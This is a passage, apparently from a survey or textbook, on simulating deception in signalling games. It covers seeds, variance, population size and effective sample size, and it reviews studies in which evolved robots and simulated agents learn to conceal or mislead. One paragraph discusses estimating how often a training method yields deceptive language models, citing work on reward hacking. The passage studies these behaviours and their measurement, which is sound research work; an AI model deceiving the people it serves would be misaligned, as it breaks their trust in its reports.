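The *interquartile mean*, a popular remedy for noisy averages, is especially risky here. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this measure, which Agarwal and colleagues proposed for comparing algorithms. It discards the top and bottom quarters of the runs and averages the rest, so that a few extreme runs cannot distort the result. If 20% of runs end with a sender that always lies and the others end in honesty, this method discards every deceptive run and gives a lying rate of zero. Patterson and colleagues say the measure is most useful across collections of tasks, which is the use its designers intended.

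### Changing one rule and keeping the seeds

To find out what a rule does, a researcher can run the game with and without it, using the same seeds for both. Each seed then gives a matched pair of runs that start with the same random numbers. Suppose the rule adds occasional checks, and the researcher runs both versions with the same 1,000 seeds. Deception persists in 200 runs without checks and 150 with them. If the two sets of runs had used different seeds, the 5-point difference would have a margin of error of 3.3 points. With matched seeds, the researcher can also see that 60 runs switched from deceptive to honest and 10 switched the other way, which reduces the margin to 1.6 points. Those 10 may also be worth examining, because the checks seem to have made them worse.

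Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, sets out the general rule. If *Y*₁ and *Y*₀ are a seed's results with and without the change, then

variance with shared seeds = variance with separate seeds − (2/*n*) × Cov(*Y*₁, *Y*₀).

When two conditions have equal variance and their results have a correlation of ρ, using the same seeds for both estimates the difference between them as precisely as 1/(1 − ρ) times as many runs with separate seeds. At a correlation of 0.9, 100 runs with shared seeds are as informative about that difference as 1,000 with separate seeds.

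Sharma tested this on a simulated economy with 100 households, in which a learning government either could or could not pay a universal basic income. Across 22 shared seeds, the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. When the government's reward combined output with equality, the payment lowered a standard measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. The 95% interval for the change ran from −0.052 to −0.027 when Sharma paired the runs by seed, and from −0.097 to 0.018 when Sharma analysed the same 44 runs as if they were independent. Only the first interval excludes zero. Sharma suggests that the seed largely determines which of a few tax regimes the government learns, and that the basic income then makes only a small adjustment within that regime.

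Pairing doesn't improve the estimate if the results are uncorrelated, and it makes the estimate worse if they are negatively correlated. A programmer can also destroy the correlation by accident. If the whole simulation uses one random-number generator, adding a random check to each round uses up extra numbers, which changes every later prize location and exploratory move. Patterson and colleagues suggest separate generators for the agents and their environment. In a deception game, it would be sensible to give the checks their own generator too.

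### Sampling games as well as seeds

Running one game with a thousand seeds shows what tends to happen in that game, but testing a general claim such as "conflict of interest makes communication rarer" requires a sample of different games. *Communication and Common Interest* (Godfrey-Smith and Martínez, 2013) samples games with three equally likely states, three signals that don't directly affect payoffs, and three acts. Each of the two players has a random whole-number payoff from 0 to 99 for each act in each state, so 18 random numbers define a game.

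Godfrey-Smith and Martínez measured conflict by comparing the players' preferences. They could not use the bias *b* of the Crawford and Sobel game, because the states and acts in their game don't lie on a line. In each of the three states, each player ranks the three acts, so the players can agree or disagree about the order of three pairs of acts. The measure of common interest, *C*, is the share of all nine pairs on which the players agree. It equals 1 if the rankings are the same in every state and 0 if they are reversed in every state. In one example, the players disagree about two pairs in the first state, none in the second and all three in the third, so *C* is 4/9.

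They took 1,500 games at each level of *C* and used a standard program to look for an equilibrium in which the receiver's acts carry information about the state. The receiver can learn about the state only from the signals, so in any such equilibrium the sender reveals something and the receiver uses it. The share of games with such an equilibrium rose steadily with *C*. It didn't reach 100% even at full agreement, because in about one in nine games a single act is best in every state, so the receiver doesn't need the signals.

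Surprisingly, a few games with *C* = 0 also had informative equilibria. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez used these cases to construct a simple example. Each cell gives the sender's payoff, then the receiver's.

| Receiver's act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 5, 5 | 2, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Act 2 | 6, 0 | 0, 6 | 3, 0 |
| Act 3 | 0, 6 | 6, 0 | 0, 3 |

In the informative equilibrium, the sender uses one signal in state 1, another in state 3, and either with equal probability in state 2. After the first signal, the receiver chooses act 1. Act 3 would earn it more in state 1, but a third of these signals come from state 2, where act 3 earns nothing, so act 1 earns more on average (4.67 points versus 4). After the second signal, the receiver chooses act 2 with probability 2/3 and act 3 otherwise. Its acts carry 0.67 bits of information about the state, out of a possible 1.58.

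This equilibrium is fragile. After the second signal, all three acts earn the receiver an average of 2 points, so the receiver could switch to act 1 without lowering its average, and the signals would then have no effect. The example is consistent with the analysis of the hostile two-box game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Here the players rank the acts in opposite orders, but in state 1, act 1 gives both of them nearly their highest payoff. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez don't claim that informative equilibria exist in games where the payoffs always add up to the same total.

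Their study concerns which equilibria exist, and they note that evolution may not easily find them. Their program can miss equilibria, so the true shares may be higher. Someone could extend the study by running learners on each game with several seeds. Running ten seeds on each of 1,500 games would still provide only 1,500 independent observations about how games differ.

Random payoffs are a questionable sample of the conflicts people care about. Patterson and colleagues advise caution with random problems for this reason, and Godfrey-Smith and Martínez acknowledge that they gave no weight to biological plausibility. The direction of their result is more useful than the exact percentages, which would change if the payoffs were drawn differently.

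### Mapping the settings

A *sensitivity analysis* repeats the ensemble over a range of settings. For the reporting game, a researcher might try 20 checking rates, 10 penalties and 5 learning rates. Running each of the 1,000 combinations with 100 seeds would take 100,000 runs. Patterson and colleagues recommend widening the range if the best result is at its edge, and testing more values where the results change sharply. For the reporting game, the algebra already shows where that sharp change will be.

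When a map covers many combinations of settings, some will show extreme results just by luck. Suppose the true deception rate is 20% at all 1,000 combinations. With 100 runs at each, the highest observed rate would be about a third. A researcher might report that combination as unusually prone to deception, but running it again with fresh seeds would give a rate of about 20%.

Choosing a measure after seeing the results causes the same problem. A deception study could report the share of false signals, the receiver's losses, the mutual information or how long the deception lasted, and each has several versions. If a rule has no effect and a researcher tests it on ten independent measures, there is a 40% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. Patterson and colleagues recommend writing down the hypothesis and the expected outcome before the experiment. Unplanned analyses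 are still worth reporting if readers can tell that they were unplanned. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), for example, labels every analysis not registered in advance as exploratory.

The plan should also cover failed runs. Patterson and colleagues warn against deleting a run or replacing it with a new seed because its numbers went out of control, since this may be how the algorithm behaves. Their attempt to reproduce a well-known result for the Soft Actor-Critic algorithm shows how much selection can matter. The original experiment used five seeds. When they used 30, the average was lower and the spread wider. Adding 10,000 random moves at the start, which the original paper didn't mention but some of its published code included, restored the average. The spread came close to the original only when they deliberately kept the best five of the 30 seeds. Selecting seeds would therefore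 have produced a graph similar to the original, though this doesn't show that the original researchers did so.

### Computing cost

Small games run fast enough to simulate thousands of times. Condorelli and Furlan's main experiment had 101,000 runs, most of which finished within a million rounds, so it needed at most about 100 billion rounds. A program that plays ten million rounds per second would finish in under three hours.

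Larger simulations benefit from graphics chips, which can apply the same operation to thousands of games at once. *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* (2026) explains the technique. The programmer writes the rules for a single game, and a software library converts them into code that advances a whole batch of games together. If the games need different treatment, for instance because only some reports are checked, the chip calculates both results for every game and keeps the one that applies. Combining many steps into one instruction to the chip made a pole-balancing task run 3.2 times as fast.

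In *Assistax* (2025), a set of tasks in which simulated robots assist people, a training run of 40 million steps took about 20 minutes with 1,024 copies of the environment in parallel, compared with about 8.3 hours for an equivalent run in older software. The comparison is rough because the two systems also differ in other ways.

Those 1,024 copies all train the same agents, so they speed up one run but don't count as 1,024 independent runs. An ensemble needs separate learners with separate seeds, which the same software can also run in parallel. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) describes experiments that combine many seeds and settings this way. Its timing tests ran 2,000 environments on one consumer graphics card.

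### A result that reversed after 100 generations

*Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (Galan and Izquierdo, 2005) rebuilt political scientist Robert Axelrod's 1986 model of how groups enforce norms. Each of 20 agents has a level of *boldness* and a level of *vengefulness*. An agent cheats if its boldness exceeds the probability that another agent will see it. The cheater gains 3 points, and every other agent loses 1. An agent that sees the cheating may punish the cheater, who then loses 9 points, while the punisher loses 2. In a second version, agents can also punish anyone who saw cheating and didn't punish it, a rule Axelrod called a metanorm. After every four rounds, successful agents leave more copies of themselves, with occasional mutations.

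Axelrod ran the second version five times for 100 generations, and the norm against cheating was established every time. He concluded that metanorms can prevent cheating if the starting conditions are favourable enough. Galan and Izquierdo ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations. After 100 generations their results matched Axelrod's, but in the long run the norm usually collapsed.

The collapse begins once cheating is rare. The few remaining cheats happen when other agents are unlikely to see them, so an agent that fails to punish a cheat is also unlikely to be caught. Vengefulness then has little effect on an agent's score and can drift downwards. Eventually so few agents punish cheating that it becomes profitable again.

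Five successes in five runs is weak evidence, since it is compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. But even a thousand runs of 100 generations would only have made Axelrod's conclusion look more certain, because the runs were too short to reach the collapse.

Galan and Izquierdo also found that small changes to the model could reverse its results:

- Dividing both the cost and the severity of metanorm punishments by ten made the norm collapse quickly.
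- Raising the reward for cheating from 3 points to 10 preserved the norm in almost all runs, because more frequent cheating exposed the agents that failed to punish.
- Choosing parents by comparing random pairs of agents led to a quick and lasting collapse.
- Cutting the mutation rate from 1% to 0.1% made the collapse faster.

*Axelrod's metanorms models* explains that if the mutation rate were exactly zero, a population of identical agents could never change, so the long-run outcome would depend on the starting conditions. Any mutation at all removes this dependence. A modeller who tests zero as a convenient low setting may therefore be testing a different kind of system from one with a low but nonzero rate.

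Galan and Izquierdo also solved a simplified version of the model algebraically. The solution suggested that a higher reward for cheating would help the norm, and they confirmed this by simulation. They had to guess how Axelrod had kept the population at 20, since he didn't specify the exact method in his paper. They don't regard their results as a criticism of Axelrod, because the necessary computing power didn't exist in 1986.

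### Errors that more runs cannot fix

The average squared error of an estimate from *n* runs has two parts:

(error in the model)² + σ²/*n*.

Running more simulations reduces random error but doesn't correct mistakes in the code. Suppose a coding slip in the reporting game lets agents file a false report on top of their honest one, which makes lying worthwhile at a checking rate of 30%. Going from 100 runs to a million would shrink the margin of error around the wrong answer without correcting it. Solving the game on paper would expose the mistake, and having a second programmer rebuild the model from its written description might too.

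Researchers who study frontier language models, the most capable ones, can examine the systems people use, but developers have usually trained each system only once or a few times. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that training large models with many random seeds is prohibitively expensive, and that studies of how ability grows with model size usually plot a single run for each size.

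To see what studies of a single model might miss, researchers took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters, and randomised its final attention layer and output layer with 80 different seeds. They then trained all 80 versions on the same mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, the models split into two groups. One group scored close to 0% because it had not learned to give answers in the required format. The other scored 25%, the level of random guessing, or better. A researcher who trained only one of these models could have concluded that such a model can learn the format or that it cannot, depending on the seed.

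A version with 1.5 billion parameters learned the format consistently from the same mixture, so larger models may vary less on a given skill. But randomising two parts of a model is a smaller change than retraining it from scratch, and the test measured question answering, not honesty. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studies models of five sizes, with ten random initialisations at each size, and finds that they acquire some skills suddenly and at random during training. The largest has 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

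Testing one model on thousands of prompts doesn't replace training it again. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) treats prompts as repeated measurements of a single trained model, and the training seed as the unit of statistical comparison. If a method has been used to train only one model, and that model is honest, the 95% upper confidence limit on the method's rate of producing deceptive models is 95%. Ten thousand prompts can still give a precise estimate of how often this model misleads people on similar prompts, which is what someone deciding whether to release it needs to know. A developer planning to train a successor with the same method also needs to know how much the outcome varies between training runs, which prompting one model cannot show.

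## Simulating large populations of interacting agents

In the two-player games, a receiver that stops believing its sender harms only that sender. In a population, a receiver misled by one agent may stop believing all of them, which harms honest senders as well as other liars. The benefit of lying then depends on how many other agents lie.

### Why lying pays best when it is rare

Suppose senders and receivers meet at random. A share *x* of the senders lie, and a share *y* of the receivers believe what they hear. If the receiver believes the message, an honest sender earns 2 points and a liar earns 4. If not, neither earns anything. A liar also loses 1 point for preparing each lie, whether or not the receiver believes it. On average, an honest sender earns 2*y* and a liar earns 4*y* − 1, so liars earn more whenever more than half of the receivers believe what they hear.

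If trust follows experience, so that the share of believers always equals the share of honest senders (*y* = 1 − *x*), a liar earns 1 − 2*x* points more per meeting than an honest sender. A lone liar earns 3 points while honest senders earn 2. When 90% of senders lie, a liar loses 0.6 points and an honest sender earns 0.2. If strategies that earn more points spread, lying settles at 50%, where every sender earns 1 point, half of what honest senders earned when nobody lied.

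This is *frequency dependence*: the payoff of a strategy changes with how common it is. The usual way to turn payoffs into a forecast is the *replicator equation*, in which the share *x*ᵢ of strategy *i* grows in proportion to its lead over the population's average payoff:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(πᵢ − π̄).

With only two strategies, the right-hand side becomes *x*(1 − *x*) times the lead of one over the other.

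Lying need not settle. Suppose trust is itself a strategy that spreads by success, so that it takes time to change. Believing an honest sender earns a receiver 1 point, believing a liar costs it 1 point, and ignoring the message earns nothing. The two shares then follow

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(2*y* − 1) and d*y*/d*t* = *y*(1 − *y*)(1 − 2*x*).

Under these equations the product *x*(1 − *x*)*y*(1 − *y*) never changes, so the population follows a closed loop. If it starts with 10% liars and 90% believers, lying swings between about 3% and 97% forever. The lying rate averages exactly 50% over a full cycle, the same as in the version that settles.

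Without the 1-point penalty for lying, a liar earns twice as much as an honest sender for as long as receivers believe either of them. Lying spreads to more than half of the senders, and receivers stop trusting messages. The result is population-wide babbling, in which receivers ignore all messages, so the remaining honest senders earn no more than the liars.

### When imitation resembles learning

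Agents in most population models don't learn from their own rewards. They copy others. Under a common rule, an agent compares its payoff with that of another agent and adopts the other's strategy with probability

1/(1 + exp[(own payoff − other's payoff)/*K*]),

where *K* is the amount of noise. With *K* = 0.1, an agent copies an equally successful one half of the time, one that is 0.1 points ahead 73% of the time, and one that is 0.5 points ahead 99% of the time. While leads are small compared with *K*, the shares follow the replicator equation at a speed that depends on *K*. Beyond that, a strategy that is far ahead spreads hardly faster than one that is moderately ahead.

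A single reinforcement learner can follow the same equation. Suppose that after taking action *a* and receiving a reward *r* between 0 and 1, it raises the probability of *a* by α*r*(1 − *P*(*a*)) and lowers the probability of every other action *b* by α*rP*(*b*). Economists call this Cross learning. The probability of *a* rises when the agent takes *a* and falls when it takes anything else, and the average of these changes is

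α*P*(*a*)(π*ₐ* − π̄).

This is the replicator equation, with one agent's probabilities in place of a population's shares. It describes the average movement, and actual learners stay close to it only if α is small.

Other learning rules depart from the replicator equation. For a REINFORCE learner choosing between two actions, the same calculation gives an extra factor of 2*P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the probability that the agent lies. The factor is 0.5 when the agent lies half of the time and 0.02 when it lies 1% of the time, so a rare lie becomes common much more slowly than the replicator equation predicts. Q-learners with a fixed exploration rate keep trying every action, whereas a strategy that has died out under the replicator equation never returns.

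Copying also transfers whole strategies. If agents act as both senders and receivers, one that copies a successful neighbour takes on its habits in both roles. Lying can therefore spread because the liars happen to be good at judging messages. A learner that rewards its sending and receiving habits separately would not credit lying for that success, so researchers should rerun an imitation simulation with learners before drawing strong conclusions about reinforcement learning from it.

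### Robots that stopped giving away food

The best evidence that misleading behaviour can arise without being programmed comes from simulated robots. In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) placed robots in groups of ten in an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. A robot gained a point for each moment near food and lost one for each moment near poison. It could also emit blue light without penalty. A neural network with 33 connection weights controlled its movement and light.

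Mitri and colleagues evolved 20 separate populations of 1,000 robots for 500 generations. Each population had 100 groups. After every generation, the best 200 robots in a population supplied the weights for the next generation, with some mutation and mixing.

The robots started with random weights and flashed at random. As they got better at finding food, they gathered around it, and their blue light revealed where it was. An index of how well the light predicted the direction of the food, on a scale from 0 to 1, peaked at about 0.12 in generation 16. But only eight robots could feed at once, so a robot that attracted others risked losing its place. Robots that didn't flash near food scored better, and the index fell steeply until about generation 46. The index stayed high when Mitri and colleagues forced robots to flash at random.

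It never reached zero, however. As the light became less informative, robots responded to it less, so lighting up near food did a robot less harm and the pressure to hide information weakened. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never lit up near food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. Cutting the mutation rate a hundredfold reduced the light near food by a third but left the amount of information roughly unchanged, because the robots also foraged better and crowded more tightly around the food.

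Going dark is a form of concealment, whereas an earlier experiment with similar robots produced false signals. *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007) compared groups of identical robots with groups of unrelated robots, under selection for either the best individuals or the best groups. When the robots were unrelated and selection favoured the best individuals, they evolved to emit light far from the food. Robots still tended to approach the light in 17 of 20 populations, and groups scored lower than groups without lights. In the other three combinations, useful signals evolved and groups scored higher than those without lights.

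Floreano and colleagues suggest that the robots' attraction to light dated from early generations, when light still marked food. The attraction weakened over the last 200 generations, which fits that explanation. As a population, the robots resemble the receiver that is slow to unlearn an old code. The signals look like functional deception, since they misled receivers and benefited senders by reducing competition. The robots' bodies and networks were the same in every treatment, so the difference between treatments came from relatedness and selection.

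### Deceivers, cooperators and open cheats

In most other population models, deception is one of the available strategies, and the question is whether it spreads. *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* (McNally and Jackson, 2013) models three strategies competing in an infinite population under the replicator equation. Conditional cooperators try to help only those who help. Honest defectors never help and don't hide it. Tactical deceivers also never help, but they conceal it, which lowers their payoff by *d*.

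Helping takes 0.5 points from the helper and gives the partner 1.5. Cooperators mistakenly help an honest defector 20% of the time. If concealment works 80% of the time, a deceiver gets help in 84% of its meetings with cooperators. In a population of cooperators, it earns 1.26 − *d* while they earn 1, so it spreads if *d* is below 0.26. Once the cooperators are gone, deceivers have nobody left to fool but still lose *d* points. Honest defectors don't lose these points, so they take over. Deception therefore disappears soon after it eliminates cooperation. If concealment works only half of the time, a deceiver earns at most 0.9, less than a cooperator, so it can't spread.

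McNally and Jackson had to assume that deception works less well as it spreads, because otherwise deceivers would not persist. They set its success rate to one minus the share of deceivers. With the payoffs above, solving for equal payoffs gives 32% deceivers when deceiving takes 0.2 points off a deceiver's payoff and 50% when it takes off 0.1. At 0.06 the share reaches 64%, but below 0.05 the mixture no longer exists and the population ends in open defection, with no deceivers left.

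McNally and Jackson also compared 24 primate species and found more reports of tactical deception in species with more forms of cooperation. They call the comparison initial support rather than an authoritative test, and the reports are mostly anecdotes.

*Costly hide and seek pays* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) puts similar strategies on a square grid. Each player plays a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours, in which two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0. A defector that exploits a cooperator earns 1 + *r*, and the cooperator loses *r*. Cooperators recognise an open defector with probability *p* and then refuse to help it. They never recognise a deceiver, but deceiving reduces its payoff by γ in every encounter. Players copy neighbours under the rule above, with *K* = 0.1. The grids range from 400 by 400 players to 6,000 by 6,000, or 36 million players.

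With *r* = 0.3 and perfect detection of open defectors, raising the cost of deception made deceivers more common. This happened because the strategies form a cycle in which cooperators displace open defectors, open defectors displace deceivers by avoiding the cost, and deceivers displace cooperators. As the cost rises, open defectors decline and eventually die out, which removes the deceivers' main rivals. A higher cost reduces deception only after the open defectors are gone.

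The grid also helps deceivers. If anyone can meet anyone, cooperators beat deceivers whenever γ exceeds *r*, but on the grid deceivers can survive at γ = 0.31. At that value, a lone deceiver among cooperators earns 4 × (1.3 − 0.31) = 3.96 points. Each of its neighbours has three cooperating partners and one deceiving one, and earns 2.7. More distant cooperators earn 4, but the deceiver's neighbours also compare themselves with the deceiver and may copy it.

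Better detection didn't reliably help cooperators either. At γ = 0.2, improving the detection of open defectors beyond a certain point led to more deceivers and left the share of cooperators almost unchanged.

### Four kinds of lie

Lies in these models always harm the victim, but Capraro, Perc and Vilone (2019), in *The evolution of lying in well-mixed populations*, varied who gains. A sender sees the roll of a die and announces a number, and the receiver guesses the roll. A receiver that disbelieves the sender picks one of the other five numbers at random. Both players get nothing if the guess is correct, but if it is wrong, the sender gets *s* and the receiver gets *r*, each between −1 and 1.

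The simulations had 500 to 1,000 players, and anyone could meet anyone. Each player had one habit as a sender and one as a receiver, played four others, and copied under the same rule with *K* = 0.1. The results for each setting are averages over up to 2,000 runs.

| Kind of lie | Sender | Receiver | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Gains | Loses | Most senders lie, most receivers disbelieve |
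| Altruistic white | Loses | Gains | Most senders lie, most receivers disbelieve |
| Pareto white | Gains | Gains | Anything from no lying to all lying, depending on the payoffs |
| Spiteful | Loses | Loses | Everyone is honest and believes |

Of these, only black lies fit Skyrms's definition of deception.

In the only equilibrium for black and altruistic lies, senders tell the truth one time in six and receivers believe them one time in six, whatever the values of *s* and *r*. A sender that names a face of the die at random also tells the truth one time in six, so this is a babbling equilibrium, and its 83% lying rate involves no successful deception.

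The simulated shares did depend on *s* and *r*, so the imitation process affected the results beyond the effect of the payoffs alone. This may be partly because *K* stayed fixed, so payoffs much smaller than 0.1 hardly affected copying. The averages may also combine very different runs, because the copying rule has no mutation and chance can leave a finite population with a single habit.

In a second study, *Lying on networks*, Capraro, Perc and Vilone (2020) arranged 500 players in a ring, each linked to its four nearest neighbours, and then added random links. Their two "small-world" networks had about 31 and 124 random links on top of the ring's 1,000. Compared with free mixing, the small-world networks made black lies rarer, but only when the liar gained less than the victim lost. The ring without random links had much less effect on black lies and a stronger effect on altruistic lies.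 The small-world networks also made Pareto white lies more common when the sender gained slightly more than the receiver. The network made no difference to spiteful lies.

So "networks promote honesty" would be a poor summary. The method as described also lets players copy anyone in the population, although they play only with their neighbours. On Szolnoki and Perc's grid, players copy only their neighbours, which lets groups of similar players form. Rerunning the ring simulation under both copying rules would show how much of the effect depends on the rule.

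### Punishing deceivers

*The evolution of deception* (Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) simulates 100 agents who play a public goods game five at a time. Each player may put 1 point into a pool. The game triples the pool and shares it equally among the players, including those who put nothing in. An agent can instead stay out and take 0.3 points. Strategies spread by imitation, with a 0.1% rate of random change. The study ran 1,000 simulations per condition, each lasting 100,000 games.

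When some agents could give up part of their payoff to punish individual free-riders, punishers made up 99.8% of the population. Sarkadi and colleagues then added deceivers, which don't contribute but pass for contributors and so escape punishment. Free-riders, including deceivers, rose to 62% of the population, and cooperative strategies fell to 19%.

Most of this result follows from the rules. In this condition, deceiving lowers an agent's payoff in proportion to the number of open free-riders, because Sarkadi and colleagues assume that visible cheating makes everyone more suspicious. A population of punishers has no open free-riders, so this penalty is zero. A deceiver there saves the 1-point contribution and the rules don't allow anyone to punish it, so it is certain to earn more than those around it. The simulation was needed to find out what happens after deceivers enter the population.

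Adding interrogators, which find and punish deceivers but ignore open free-riders, left free-riders at about 60%. The only institution that worked had the same agents punish individual free-riders and interrogate suspected deceivers. Its success depended on how strongly agents favoured better strategies when imitating others. Cooperative strategies reached 28% with an imitation strength of 1,000, and 77% with infinite strength, which also reduced deceivers to 6%.

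Sarkadi and colleagues call an imitation strength of 1,000 weak or intermediate. In the usual formula, imitation strength is 1/*K*, so 1,000 is a hundred times as sensitive as *K* = 0.1, and an agent would copy another with a lead of 0.01 points almost every time. If their rule has that form, the difference between 28% and 77% comes from how agents respond to nearly equal scores. That is a weak basis for their conclusion that societies should police deception in a decentralised way.

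Harsher penalties have a clearer effect when punishing is profitable. Clark and Kimbrough (2017), in *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling*, simulated 3,000 agents in three castes. Agents signal their strength before a possible fight, and the winner takes more from a loser that signalled falsely. The populations began with 85% deceivers. Severe punishment eliminated deception, while milder punishment left some deception, at rates that varied by caste.

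### Which findings recur

| Study | Agents in one run | How strategies spread | Who meets whom | Source of the deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitri and colleagues | 1,000 | Selection and mutation | Groups of ten | Evolved from light and movement |
| McNally and Jackson | Infinite | Replicator equation | Anyone | Supplied as a strategy |
| Szolnoki and Perc | 160,000 to 36 million | Copying neighbours | Four neighbours | Supplied as a strategy |
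| Capraro and colleagues, 2019 | 500 to 1,000 | Copying anyone | Anyone | Supplied as a strategy |
| Sarkadi and colleagues | 100 | Copying and random change | Random groups of five | Supplied as a strategy |

The most consistent finding is that deceivers depend on agents that cooperate or believe. Where those agents disappear, hiding one's cheating is no longer worthwhile. McNally and Jackson's model and Szolnoki and Perc's both show this, but the second is a special case of a more general model that McNally and Jackson developed, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate discoveries. In *Information-theoretic models of deception*, Kopp, Korb and Mills (2018) found something similar in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a few deceivers that invaded only briefly could push a much larger population towards permanent defection.

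The robots evolved to hide and mislead, although nobody had given them either strategy. The researchers did choose an arena where two robots in ten couldn't feed, and that crowding created the conflict. The other four studies can show when deception survives, but not that agents would have discovered it.

Raising the cost of deception can either increase or reduce the number of deceivers. Kopp and colleagues found that deceivers' ability to establish themselves was highly sensitive to this cost, because it put them at a disadvantage against other agents. On the grid, deceivers at first gained from a higher cost. McNally and Jackson's equations produce both patterns: raising the cost from 0.04 to 0.06 increases the long-run share of deceivers from zero to 64%, and raising it further reduces that share. One therefore cannot predict that a higher cost will reduce deception without knowing whether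 open cheats are competing with the deceivers.

### Population size is a setting

In an infinite population, a strategy with any constant lead spreads for certain. In a finite one, luck affects who copies whom. Suppose a single liar appears among honest agents, lying always leads by Δ = 0.01 points, and agents copy with *K* = 0.1. The probability that lying eventually takes over a population of *N* agents is

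(1 − *e*^(−Δ/*K*))/(1 − *e*^(−*N*Δ/*K*)).

In a population of 100 agents, lying has a 9.5% chance of taking over when it starts with a single liar. It dies out in about nine runs in ten, so someone who ran the model only a few times could conclude that honest populations resist invasion by liars. Under the replicator equation with the same payoffs, lying always takes over.

Cycles are even more sensitive to population size. In the example where lying swings between 3% and 97%, a population of 10,000 senders has about 340 liars at the low point, but a population of 100 has only three. If chance removes those three, the cycle ends in permanent honesty. If it removes the last three honest senders at the other extreme, lying becomes universal and trust dies out. Such errors, which shrink or vanish as the population grows, are called *finite-size effects*.

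Changing the population size can also change how often new behaviours appear and how much agents compete for resources. At a random-change rate of 0.1%, a population of 100 produces about one new behaviour every ten rounds of updating, while a population of 10,000 produces about ten per round. In the robots' arena, groups of eight instead of ten would all have fit around the food, so they would have had less reason to hide it. A modeller who enlarges a population has to decide which of these quantities to keep constant, and report the choice.

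Szolnoki and Perc checked for finite-size effects most thoroughly. They measured the variance in the share of deceivers and multiplied it by the number of players. With *r* = 0.7 and deception that greatly lowered a player's score, this product stayed finite as the grid grew, so larger grids had smaller swings. When deception lowered the score only slightly, the product grew without limit as the setting approached the point where deceivers die out, so a larger grid could not steady the population. Near abrupt transitions, even 36 million players sometimes failed to reach the most stable outcome from a random arrangement, and Szolnoki and Perc had to use prepared starting arrangements as well. Sarkadi and colleagues list only one population size, 100 agents, so their main results don't show whether 1,000 agents would behave the same way.

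### Counting worlds instead of agents

Large populations produce impressive totals, but agents in the same run, or world, are not independent observations. Suppose a study has *n* separate worlds with *m* agents in each, and let ρ be the correlation between two agents in the same world. For estimating an average, the data are worth

*nm*/[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

independent agents. With 20 worlds of 1,000 agents and a correlation of 0.5, this is 20,000/500.5, or about 40.

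If 20% of the agents lie, treating all 20,000 as independent gives a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. The correct margin is about 12 points, because the sample is equivalent to only 40 independent agents. Running 20 more worlds would double that number to 80, but putting 100,000 agents in each existing world would leave it at about 40. Even a correlation of 0.01 would make the 20,000 agents equivalent to only about 1,800 independent ones.

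The simplest remedy is to calculate one number per world and analyse those numbers. Mitri and colleagues did this when they compared experiments, using 20 averages, one for each population, although their histograms of behaviour drew on 200,000 robots. It is less clear how many independent worlds Sarkadi and colleagues simulated. They write that each run after the first starts from the population that the previous run produced. If "run" means a whole simulation rather than a single game, their 1,000 simulations form one chain and are less independent than their significance tests assume.

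A single very large world can be informative if distant parts of it hardly affect each other. On a large grid, a cluster of deceivers in one corner has little effect on a cluster far away, so the grid works somewhat like many small worlds side by side. Szolnoki and Perc's fluctuation measure can be used to check whether this is true. If the players were independent, the measure would equal the deceivers' share times everyone else's share, which is never more than 0.25. Dividing the measure's actual value by that product gives the factor by which correlation reduces the effective number of players. Where the measure grows without limit, the deceivers' share rises and falls in step across whole regions of the grid, and adding more players provides almost no new information.

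## Adding memory, models of other minds, and overseers

The agents in the two-box game have no memory of earlier rounds, no model of what the other agent believes, and no overseer. A modeller who wants to know what each of these would contribute has to add them separately, because the effects of two additions can cancel each other out.

### A receiver that remembers one round

Suppose half of the rounds in the two-box game are friendly and half are hostile, and each round has a 90% chance of being the same kind as the one before. The sender tells the truth in friendly rounds and lies in hostile ones. Half of the signals are then true, so a receiver without memory finds the prize half of the time whatever it does. A receiver that remembers whether the last signal was true can follow the next signal after a true one and choose the other box after a false one, which finds the prize in 90% of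 rounds.

After a false signal, the receiver will reverse what it hears, so a sender with the same memory can mislead it with a true signal in a hostile round and help it with another false one in a friendly round. The sender then gets its point in every round, and the receiver again finds the prize half of the time. If the modeller had added both memories at once, the receiver's success rate would have stayed at 50%, and memory would have seemed irrelevant.

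Memory also makes the table of situations grow quickly. A receiver that remembers the signal and the location of the prize for each of the last *m* rounds has 2 × 4*ᵐ* situations to learn about. That is 8 for one round, 2,048 for five and about two million for ten. Researchers who need long histories therefore tend to replace the table with a neural network with a memory component.

### A buyer that plans around the seller's inference

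An agent with a model of another mind can predict a response it has never seen. Psychologists call the ability to reason about others' beliefs and desires *theory of mind*. *Emergent Deception and Skepticism via Theory of Mind* (Schulz, Alon and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated buyer and seller with this ability, and *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) presents the full analysis.

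The buyer enters a T-shaped maze with an apple at the end of one arm and an orange at the end of the other. It walks to one fruit and eats it, earning the fruit's value minus the distance. The seller sees the choice and the distances, but not how much the buyer values each fruit. The seller then sets prices for a second round, in which the buyer buys one fruit and earns its value minus the price, which goes to the seller. The two values add up to 10, and so do the two distances and the two prices. The buyer sends no message, so its walk is the only signal, and because walking reduces the buyer's reward, this is not cheap talk.

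The agents come in levels, and each assumes that the other is exactly one level below it:

- The level −1 buyer treats its two choices separately and takes whichever fruit earns more at the time.
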